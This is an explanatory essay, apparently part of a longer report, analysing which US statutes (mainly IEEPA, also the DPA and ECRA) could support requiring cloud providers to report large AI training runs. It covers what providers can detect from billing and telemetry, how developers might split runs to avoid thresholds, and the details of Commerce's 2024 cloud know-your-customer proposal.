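# Legal authority for requiring cloud providers to report on AI training for security purposes

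## What cloud providers can see, and what a reporting duty needs from the law

A cloud provider rents processing, storage and networking to customers who run their own software on it. Regulators call this business infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the best-known providers, and their customers include many developers of large AI models. When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the provider's billing and engineering records contain evidence of the training. Since 2023, the United States government has looked for ways to make providers report that evidence.

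A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give the government information. It is distinct from a ban, a license requirement or a duty only to keep records, and it must be based on a statute. American officials have looked mainly to three statutes, all of which Congress passed for other purposes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the President direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes controls on exports of civilian technology with military uses. Because a provider can report only what it knows, deciding whether any of these statutes can support a reporting duty starts with the technical question of what providers can see.

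### How a training run uses rented chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A cloud provider keeps its chips in computers called nodes, often eight chips to a node, and joins the nodes with a fast internal network. To train a model, a customer reserves a block of nodes for weeks or months, connects over the internet, and copies in its software and training data.

The software then repeats one cycle a very large number of times. Each group of chips takes a share of the data, runs it through the model, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and works backward to find how each of the model's numerical weights should change. The chips pool these corrections over the network, adjust the weights and start again. Working backward takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as running the data forward, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With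 Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). This is one reason training looks different from ordinary use of a finished model. At the end the customer copies out the weights, and the whole process can happen without anyone at the provider opening a file.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The most important threshold in American policy is 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set for reporting.

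### What the provider's records show

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) spoke to commercial providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they already collect. Every provider holds customers' names, billing addresses, card data and the IP addresses they log in from. Customers can fake much of this, but billing records are far harder to falsify because the provider itself counts which chips a customer held and for how many hours. For maintenance, providers also track power consumption and the traffic between nodes, and some track how busy each chip is.

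Chip-hours convert into operations, as Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out. Take the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training when the 10^26 threshold appeared. Its rated peak is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume 40% utilization. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, and one chip therefore performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. The number of chips needed is:

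10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500

That appears on the invoice as about 70 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure, around 60,000 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization, but that implies a peak of only about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. At the rated peak and the same utilization, the run would take about 38,000 chips for 90 days.

A provider knows exactly how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it must measure or assume utilization to estimate how many operations the customer ran. The estimate also depends on numerical precision, since the H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Billing data is still enough to calculate an upper limit. Even at 100% utilization, a customer with fewer than about 13,000 H100s for 90 days could not have reached 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Very few customers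 rent on that scale, so a provider can rule out nearly all of its customers from billing data alone.

For the customers who remain, the provider can often tell training from other work. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between nodes and exchange little data with the outside internet. Rahman and Tajdari tested how well such signals identify training. Without examining code or data, they recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised or unfamiliar workloads. It also labeled about 3% of non-training runs as training. That error rate would produce more false reports than a regulator could handle if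 providers applied the classifier to every customer, but it matters much less for the few customers with tens of thousands of chips. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about a cluster of 30,000.

A provider may not need software readings to detect training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes using an electrical probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

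### What the provider cannot see

A provider can know that a customer is training a model without knowing why. It can ask for a statement of purpose, but Egan and Heim concede that this can be difficult to verify in practice. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to lock even the provider out of the customer's data. Providers also do not ordinarily inspect the files that contain the model's design, its training data and the settings of the run. A duty to report any of these would in effect require providers to pass on what the customer chose to declare.

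Providers also can't see a run's total computation when a developer splits it between them. Suppose a developer rents 32,500 H100s from one provider for 45 days, copies out the half-trained model, and finishes the job on the same number of chips at another. Each provider counts 5 × 10^25 operations, and neither has anything to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track the rate of computation as well as the total. The rate would expose this developer, because each provider would see one customer holding enough chips for a reportable run. If the developer used both providers at the same time, each would see only half the rate, but the two halves of the run would have to keep exchanging updates, and providers meter the data that leaves their clusters.

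*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the more pessimistic view that an inspector should assume one actor may control many apparently separate customers. Providers could share information to catch this, although Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. A government that received reports from every provider could add up the computing use itself, but the reporting threshold would have to be low enough to capture the separate parts of a divided training run.

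### Why governments want the reports

One motive for a reporting duty comes from export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a company barred from buying a chip can still rent access to one over a network. Egan and Heim described this gap in 2023 and argued against closing it with a blanket ban, which they thought would reduce American providers' market share and push Chinese customers toward suppliers beyond American oversight. They favored monitoring first because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, but nobody can recall an exported one.

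The gap was still open three years later. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people familiar with the matter who said that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China because they expected Washington to tighten the rules. Days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the export rules, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

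The other motive is early warning, which applies to American customers as much as to foreign ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, so regulators can use a run's size to decide whether to examine it. A provider often learns the size before the run begins, because the customer specifies it in the contract.

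This argument has weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text) made up 90 to 99% of training compute and predicted capability fairly well. Developers now make much of their progress through later stages and data generated by other models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and often considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for proposals that depend on verifying compute.

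A 10^26 trigger would therefore miss some of the models it was meant to catch. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover any customer using about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, so providers would file more reports, and more of them would be about nothing alarming. Providers also can't easily switch to a better measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses basing limits on AI development on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. But that number is produced by the customer's own software, which the provider does not inspect. Provider reports are more reliable as a record of who is using how much computing power than as a measure of how dangerous the resulting model will be.

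### The know-your-customer idea

The first detailed proposals borrowed from banking. American banks must verify who their customers are, find out who ultimately owns or controls a company that opens an account, monitor what happens in the account and report suspicious activity. Lawyers call these duties know-your-customer, or KYC. Brad Smith of Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI, and in October 2023 Egan and Heim developed the idea into a scheme. Providers would verify any customer whose use approached a compute threshold, and would report those that matched "high-risk" profiles drawn up by the government. Egan and Heim proposed setting the threshold initially at the scale of models such as GPT-4, so that the scheme would affect only a handful of developers, and revising it regularly.

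Heim and colleagues extended the idea in March 2024, proposing that providers keep records on domestic as well as foreign developers, check customers' claims and, in some cases, cut off customers who broke the rules. They proposed less reporting than the banking comparison might suggest. In many cases, they thought, a provider should hold the records and hand them over only when existing law required it, with automatic reports for cases such as a very large training run.

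Part of the idea has since been added to the export rules. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the Chinese recipient to vet its customers and, if the recipient will rent out the chips, requires the exporter to identify certain remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

### From statute to demand

A federal agency can make a company hand over information only if Congress has granted that power by statute. Congress often grants it to the President, who delegates it to a department by executive order. Another order may direct the department to use the power for a particular purpose. The department usually acts by making a rule. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the public comments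 afterward. Where the statute allows, the department can also send companies a survey or a subpoena without making a rule.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traces the legal authority for one reporting requirement from statute to agency. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated that authority to the Commerce Department, and Executive Order 14110 later told Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. By late January 2024 Commerce said it was requiring these reports, but by July it had still not published a rule.

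The duty lapsed when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation did not change section 705 or the 2012 delegation, so a president could have reimposed the duty with a new order the next day. A president can therefore create or end a duty of this kind quickly. However, no order can add to the authority the statute grants, and a company that objects to a demand will look for a step between the statute and the demand that exceeds that authority.

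### Five questions for each power

A statute's usefulness for this purpose depends on five things: what triggers the power, who must report, which customers they must report on, what information they must provide and how often, and what the penalty is for noncompliance.

The trigger for a reporting duty has a legal part, such as a declared emergency or an export, and usually a factual part, such as a training run above a certain size. Resellers, foreign subsidiaries and developers that own their data centers complicate the question of who must report. Heim and colleagues worry that a developer could escape the duty by calling its computing "internal", and that a provider with a financial stake in a developer has reason to help it hide a run.

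The statutes differ most in which customers they cover. A power over foreign transactions does not reach an American start-up, however large its training run, and it can miss a foreign buyer behind an American shell company unless the provider must trace ownership. Providers can easily report a customer's identity and chip-hours, but they must rely on the customer to tell them the run's purpose and the model's design. Officials can use a single survey to learn who trained a model last year, but they need an ongoing reporting duty to get warning of a run in progress.

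Banking history shows why a reporting duty needs a penalty. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to evade reporting.

Bullock and colleagues consider all three statutes among the more promising existing powers, but they doubt that existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. A reporting duty would require much less, and each statute suggests a different version of it.

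| Statute | Kind of reporting duty it suggests |
|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | Providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs by them |
| DPA (1950) | Companies in the United States answer government surveys about their computing capacity and its use |
| ECRA (2018) | Chip exporters and data center operators report on who uses controlled chips, as a condition of getting or keeping them |

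## Emergency economic powers: what the statute allows and whom it reaches

In January 2021, President Trump used IEEPA to issue Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Until then, presidents had used the act mainly for economic sanctions. Bullock and colleagues cite a count showing that the act was the sole or main authority in 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976.

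### The threat and the emergency

Section 1701 of title 50 lets the President declare an emergency under the act only if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President makes this finding himself and does not need a vote of Congress, but he must consult Congress where possible, report to it at once and report again at least every six months.

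Companies can still challenge how an agency uses the power. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and the Commerce Department then listed prohibited transactions that would have effectively shut down the app in the United States. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the government argued before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Congress had kept oversight of emergency powers for itself. The court disagreed, holding that Congress oversees the emergency declaration but judges can review Commerce's list as they would any other agency action.

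An emergency ends automatically after a year unless the President renews it in the 90 days before its anniversary, according to his message in the Congressional Record's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026). President Obama declared the emergency behind the cloud rules on April 1, 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over "malicious cyber-enabled activities" from abroad. President Trump extended it for a year beyond April 1, 2026, in a notice dated March 24, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency. Treasury also still adds cyber-related entries to its sanctions list, as in OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), dated February 24.

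Section 1701(b) also limits these powers to threats for which the President has declared an emergency, and a new threat requires a new declaration. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), three TikTok creators argued that the emergency Commerce had cited did not cover its list of prohibited transactions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for them on another ground and did not decide this question.

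The cyber emergency concerns hacking, and the 2024 cloud proposal stayed within it by asking for reports on models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. A duty to report every large training run by a Chinese company, out of concern about biological weapons or evasion of the chip controls, would fit that emergency less well. The technology supply-chain emergency, which *Continuation of the National Emergency* (Trump, 2026) renewed in May, is not an obvious substitute. It concerns the danger of foreign adversaries' technology in American networks, whereas a Chinese cloud customer is buying American technology. The President could solve the problem by declaring a new emergency about foreign AI development, which would require his signature and a report to Congress.

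### What the President may control

Section 1702(a)(1), in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, contains the main grant of power. It lets the President investigate, regulate, compel, cancel or prohibit a dealing, or freeze it during an investigation. Dealings include acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting property, as well as any transaction involving it. The power covers only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and a person or property involved must be subject to American jurisdiction.

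A provider in Virginia is plainly a person the act covers, and renting out chips is plainly a transaction. On an ordinary reading, the act does not cover a Malaysian company that serves a Chinese customer from its own data center in Malaysia. The overseas subsidiary of an American provider is a less clear case. It is a foreign company, but its American parent may hold the billing records, and the President can demand records in the "custody or control" of anyone he could require to report.

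### The reporting clause

Under section 1702(a)(2), the President may require "any person" to keep full records of an act or transaction that paragraph (1) covers, and to give complete information about it under oath "before, during, or after" it takes place. He can also ask about interests in foreign property, property in which a foreigner has or once had an interest, and whatever else he needs to know to enforce paragraph (1).

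This wording suits cloud computing well. Commerce could ask for the contract before a training run starts, the chip-hours used while it is under way, and the final invoice afterward. It could also ask for any ownership records the provider has. Commerce would need no separate authority to ask for ongoing reports.

A reporting duty is easier to defend than a ban, partly because the statute expressly authorizes the government to require reports. The government would not have to argue that "regulate" includes a power Congress never mentioned, the argument it lost at the Supreme Court over tariffs. The act's exemptions also limit only the power to "regulate or prohibit", not the power to investigate or require reports. And a customer whose provider files a report keeps its access to chips and its half-trained model, so it has weaker grounds for a legal challenge than a customer who has been cut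 off.

Under section 1702(a)(3), nobody, including a provider, is liable in court for what they do in good faith to comply with an order under the act. A foreign customer that sued its provider for breaking a confidentiality agreement would have to overcome that defense.

The clause applies only when the President is "exercising the authorities granted by paragraph (1)", so it does not authorize the government to require reports on all AI training. The government must be investigating, regulating or prohibiting some class of dealings with a foreign interest. It can investigate without first banning anything, but it needs a transaction or some foreign property to investigate. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that using open-source software requires no transaction, which leaves a gap in powers that depend on transactions. If a Chinese laboratory downloads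 an American open-weight model and runs it on its own chips, the government has very little to ask an American company about. If the laboratory rents chips from an American provider to train the model further, the rental is a transaction that the government can ask the provider about.

The maximum civil penalty in the code is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and willful violations are crimes. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a contract for a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would be worth about $140 million, and a provider that failed to report it could face a penalty of up to $280 million.

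### Is rented computing "property"?

IEEPA does not define property, but Treasury's sanctions rules do. Their long list runs from bank deposits and leaseholds to patents, and includes both services and contracts "of any nature whatsoever". A cloud agreement counts as property as either a service or a contract, even though the customer only rents the chips.

It is less certain whether a court would accept the definition. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A few months later, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote an opinion on what "property" means in IEEPA for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

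The case concerned Tornado Cash, software on the Ethereum blockchain that pools and shuffles cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, relying partly on the same cyber emergency that supports the cloud rules, and six users sued. The dispute was about "immutable smart contracts". These programs run automatically, and their developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove them.

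Willett held that property, in its ordinary meaning, must be capable of being owned. An owner can exclude other people, but nobody could stop anyone from using this code. The North Korean hackers could use it even with sanctions in place.

Treasury responded that its longstanding definition of property covered contracts and services, and that Tornado Cash's code was both. It argued that the code was a contract because publishing it made a standing offer to the public, as a vending machine does, and a service because it performed a useful act for other people. Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the code, as a patent owner profits from a patent.

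The court rejected each of these arguments. A contract needs two parties, and here one side was only software. A vending machine has an owner who can unplug it, but no one could shut off the immutable programs. The code was a tool that people used in providing a service, not a service itself, and the record did not show that Tornado Cash earned fees from the immutable programs.

The court's reasoning leads to a different result for rented chips at nearly every step. The provider owns the chips, decides who may use them and can disconnect a customer at any moment. The contract is between two identifiable companies. Willett also accepted that a person can own a right to services, such as a homeowner's trash collection or a client's legal work. A customer with 32,500 chips reserved for 90 days has much the same kind of right. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado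 Cash* likewise concludes that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where someone keeps control of the network service.

One part of the opinion could still help a cloud customer. The court relied on a dictionary that defines a service as human effort, and a rented cluster runs for weeks with very little human effort from the provider. The customer could argue that it is renting a tool rather than receiving a service. I doubt this argument would succeed, because the right to use someone else's machine for a fixed period is itself something a person can own.

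 The court also left open how much weight Treasury's definition deserves, given that section 1704 expressly lets the President write definitions.

### Four customers

The reach of these powers also depends on whose interest counts as foreign. The cyber sanctions rules, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect", and a foreign person as anyone who is not a U.S. person, a category that includes companies organized under American law. How broadly these definitions apply varies with the customer.

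The first case is a company in Shanghai that rents chips in a Virginia data center. The company is a foreign national, and its contract, data and model weights on the provider's disks are all property. The provider and the chips are in the United States, so IEEPA clearly covers this customer. If the company buys through an American reseller, its interest becomes indirect. The definition still includes indirect interests, but the provider may not know that the company exists, so a reporting duty would depend on the reseller passing on what it knows.

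Whether the statute reaches a Delaware company with a Chinese parent is a harder question. The subsidiary is a U.S. person, and under ordinary corporate law a parent owns its subsidiary's shares, not its assets. But the statute's phrase "any interest" and the government's past practice both support coverage. The TikTok order applied to ByteDance "or its subsidiaries", and Commerce reasoned that Chinese law could compel ByteDance to cooperate wherever those subsidiaries were. Courts blocked the prohibitions, but not because they covered subsidiaries. A rule covering foreign-controlled subsidiaries would probably survive a court challenge, especially if it required only reports.

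Suppose an American start-up has sold 8% of its shares to a fund in Abu Dhabi. A court that no longer defers to Treasury would have good reason to reject the claim that this gives the fund an interest in the start-up's cloud contract. Read literally, the statute gives the fund an indirect interest in everything the start-up owns, but foreigners hold shares in most large American companies, so on that reading the foreign-interest requirement would exclude almost nobody. Treasury itself uses a threshold in its sanctions work, treating blocked persons as having an interest in a company's property once they own half or more of the company. The government would have a stronger case for asking about the investment, which is the fund's own property, or about a deal that gave the fund rights in the finished model.

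The statute does not reach a wholly American laboratory that rents American chips. The government could argue that the training data creates a foreign connection, since it almost certainly includes text whose copyright belongs to foreigners. But that argument would bring nearly every training run in the country under an act about foreign threats, and it is difficult to imagine a court accepting it.

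The government has narrower ways to reach the laboratory. If the laboratory rents a data center in Norway, it has an interest in foreign property, which the reporting clause specifically mentions. If it sells access to its model abroad, those sales are foreign transactions, and Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require safety evaluations before they take place. A provider may also have to ask the laboratory who owns it, because the provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking every customer. The clause on information "otherwise necessary" for enforcement gives reasonable support for that question, but much less for requiring a report on the laboratory's training run once the answer shows no foreign owner.

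### Communications and informational materials

Section 1702(b) removes some subjects from the President's power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly", and two of them could matter for AI. One is personal communication that transfers nothing of value, which Congress exempted in 1977. The other is the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added that exemption in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. The statute's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

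Both TikTok cases depended on these exemptions. Commerce said that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, such as app distribution and internet hosting. The court in *Marland* looked at the effect, and reasoned that the prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials because they would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with users abroad. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) takes its title from that ruling's idea of an area where the act cannot apply.

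The Washington court reached the same result by asking what the government was trying to control. It drew on *Walsh v. Brady*, an earlier case about a businessman who could not travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The travel rules in that case lawfully burdened his imports because their purpose was to deny Cuba hard currency. Commerce, by contrast, wrote that it aimed to keep Americans' data from China and Chinese propaganda out of the United States, and it described the data as text, images, video and audio. The court also held that a message is exempt even if the platform profits from carrying it, because only value exchanged between the people communicating counts. Both rulings were preliminary injunctions. The judges found the challengers likely to win but never reached a final judgment.

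Training data looks much like the material in those cases. One of Commerce's stated fears was that China would use Americans' images and voices to train recognition algorithms, but the court still treated the data as exempt. An order forbidding a foreign customer to copy a collection of books or videos out of an American data center would face the objection that the material is exempt.

It is more doubtful whether the exemption covers model weights, and Bullock and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The argument for exempting weights is that they are digital information and the statutory list is expressly incomplete. The argument against is that people read, watch or listen to everything on the list, but they cannot read weights, which control what a computer does. The 1994 conference report also linked the exemption to material that the First Amendment protects, so the answer may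 depend on whether courts regard weights as speech.

Another difficulty is that a model does not exist when the customer signs the cloud contract. Under a Treasury rule, the exemption does not cover materials "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, or services that help to create them. If the rule were applied to AI, the government could control training even if finished weights were exempt. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the rule too broad, because restricting a service can indirectly control the information it produces. A ban on renting chips to Chinese developers, adopted expressly to stop them from obtaining model weights, would be open to the same criticism.

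A duty to report chip-hours and customer identities is much less open to legal challenge. It stops no data or weights from crossing a border, so it has little of the effect that concerned the court in *Marland*, and its aim is to find out who is using the chips. The government can also argue that investigating an activity is different from regulating it. A provider could reply by citing the dictionary definition used in the Washington case, under which regulating means controlling an activity through rules, and compulsory reporting is certainly a rule. Neither TikTok decision settles that argument, because both concerned prohibitions. The provider's case would be stronger if Commerce combined the reports with a power to cut customers off, or also demanded copies of the training data.

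## Reporting rules made under emergency powers: the 2024 cloud proposal and the rules in force

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to tell Commerce when one of them used rented chips to train a large model. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), relies on IEEPA throughout. Commerce does not appear to have made it final, but the text shows in detail how a reporting duty based on emergency powers would work.

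### Where the proposal came from

Most of the proposal comes from the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which is about hacking and does not mention AI. President Trump signed it on January 19, the last full day of his first term. The order describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, then move to new servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain records. Foreign resellers make this easier because they may not know who their customers are. The order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and letting Commerce restrict hackers' accounts.

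Commerce missed that deadline by two and a half years. It asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21 responses. By the time it had a draft, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to add a rule that providers report AI training by foreign customers, and section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

Biden used the existing cyber emergency for this, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). Because that emergency concerns hacking, the proposal limited reporting to large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

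### Identifying the customer

The duties would apply to any U.S. person offering cloud infrastructure, including American resellers. Commerce defined infrastructure broadly enough to include free trials, content delivery networks and proxy services, whose customers may never use an AI chip. It left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond the order. A subsidiary in Singapore that resold its parent's capacity would probably still count as a foreign reseller, but one that owned its data center would probably not be covered.

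Each provider would write a customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners (individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25% of it) were U.S. persons. If they all were, the rules would not apply to the account. Otherwise the provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account, and would check them until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

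The 25% test partly covers the Delaware company with a Chinese parent. If a Chinese individual owns a quarter of the parent, and the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the provider should find a foreign beneficial owner and verify that person. But the definition of a foreign customer depends only on the customer itself, and a Delaware company is a U.S. person. The AI report would therefore depend on showing that the company was acting "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. The report form has a space for a customer's foreign beneficial owner, which suggests that Commerce meant to cover this case, but the operative text could be clearer.

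Providers would also certify their programs to Commerce every year. In the certification, a provider would list its foreign resellers, give its number of customers, and explain what it planned to do about each foreign account it had failed to verify. It would also describe the tools it used to detect a training run that might need reporting. Having to tell Commerce that it had no such tools would give a provider a fairly strong incentive to build some.

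Commerce could exempt a provider that ran a good program against abuse of its services. The exemption would remove most of the identification duties, but the provider would still have to report on AI training.

### Resellers and special measures

Commerce cannot easily penalize a foreign reseller for failing to check its customers, so the proposal instead regulates the American provider's contract with the reseller. A provider could sell only to foreign resellers that kept their own identification programs, and it would collect their certifications each year and pass them on. A provider that knew a reseller had broken the rules and had not fixed the problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce said it could not estimate how many foreign resellers existed because only the providers know.

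The proposal also contains two "special measures" from Order 13984. Commerce could ban or restrict accounts held by people in a foreign country where many customers or resellers use American cloud services for hacking. It could also ban or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Commerce would first consult other departments and consider the competitive harm to American providers. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

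The draft gives conflicting dates for when a measure would start. The preamble says 30 days after publication. The rule text says Commerce would impose the measure as soon as it issued its decision, but also that no provider need act for 180 days. Six months' notice would do little against a hacker who changes servers within hours. Under Order 13984, the 180 days run from the final identification rule, so Commerce cannot use the special measures without a final rule.

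The measures require evidence of hacking, so training a large model would not be enough to trigger one. But a customer could reasonably see the training report as a step toward losing its account. Commerce would hold both powers under the same rules, and its reviews of providers would consider whether foreigners were likely to use their services to train models of concern. This weakens the argument that a report only gathers information and does not regulate anything.

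### What would trigger a training report

A provider would report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. Commerce borrowed the definition from its export rules, under which knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Commerce can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider would not have to open a customer's files, but it could not ignore the purpose of an order for 30,000 AI chips.

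The proposal gives four examples of covered transactions:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's chips.
- An American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model.
- An American company trains a model for a foreign client, and changes during the run give it reason to believe that a model outside the definition will now fall within it.
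- An American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in someone else's building. The company doing the training files the report, and the owner of the building does not.

Large cloud companies often invest in AI developers in the way the second example describes. That example would stop a provider from treating the arrangement as an investment rather than a sale of computing.

The definition of a reportable model has two layers. The first is a description, which requires the model to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern", and to be able to help with some part of malicious cyber activity. The listed examples include finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and producing disinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive email, so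 the description excludes very little. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that it could capture transactions involving every sufficiently large model.

The second layer was supposed to be more precise. Commerce would publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of computing, and any model that met them would be covered. The proposal doesn't specify an amount. Order 14110 had an interim test, to apply until Commerce set its own, that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large, tightly connected cluster in one data center.

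Commerce planned to set the conditions through "interpretive rules", which an agency can normally issue without public comment. This would let it keep up with the technology but create a legal weakness. An interpretive rule explains a duty that already exists, and courts do not normally give it the force of law. Here the number in the rule would decide who had to report and who faced penalties, and the preamble called Commerce's determination "binding". A provider could argue that Commerce had to take comments on the number. Commerce might answer that the rule concerned foreign affairs, which federal law exempts from the usual procedure. It would be simpler to put a number in the regulation and amend it when necessary.

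### One report from order to filing

Suppose Commerce had finalized the rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations. On March 1, a developer in Seoul signs a contract to rent 33,000 H100 chips from a provider in Virginia for 90 days, starting April 1. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform just over 10^26 operations in that time.

The provider identified the company when the company opened its account, so it knows where the company is organized and which individuals own 25% or more. The sales contract lists the number of chips and the dates. The provider asks what the chips are for, and the company says it will train a language model. The provider now has knowledge of a covered transaction, and its report is due within 15 calendar days, by March 16.

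The first part of the report identifies the customer and its ultimate owner and gives payment details and IP addresses. The second part covers the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also covers the policies that protect the finished model's weights, and any security breach in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code. The provider can fill in most of this from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer about past breaches and would have no good way to check the answer. The initial form does not cover training data, model design or safety test results.

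Commerce receives the report about two weeks before training begins. It can then ask for more information on anything that raises a national security concern, and the provider has 15 days to respond. The provider does not have to wait for permission, so training starts on April 1 unless another rule prevents it. If the customer had started training on the day it signed, Commerce might not have learned of the run until two weeks after it began.

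If the developer had bought the same chips through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would report to the Virginia provider by March 16, and the provider would report to Commerce by March 31, the day before the run is due to begin.

Suppose the developer extends its contract by 30 days in June. The total rises by a third, but the draft does not clearly require the provider to update its report. A provider must correct a report that was "inaccurate when filed", and this one was accurate. Commerce would learn of the extension only if it asked. If the original order had been for 60 days, the extension to 90 would have taken the run over the threshold, and the provider would have had to file its first report then.

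A provider that failed to report could face the civil penalties that IEEPA allows. For a willful violation, the proposal lists a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. It also prohibits false or misleading statements to Commerce. A provider would have a reasonable defense if it relied on a customer's plausible false answer, but not if it never asked.

### Objections and answers

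Commerce answered the 2021 comments in its proposal, but those comments predated the AI report. It would have answered the 2024 comments, which were due by April 29, in a final rule. The government has therefore published very little defense of the AI report.

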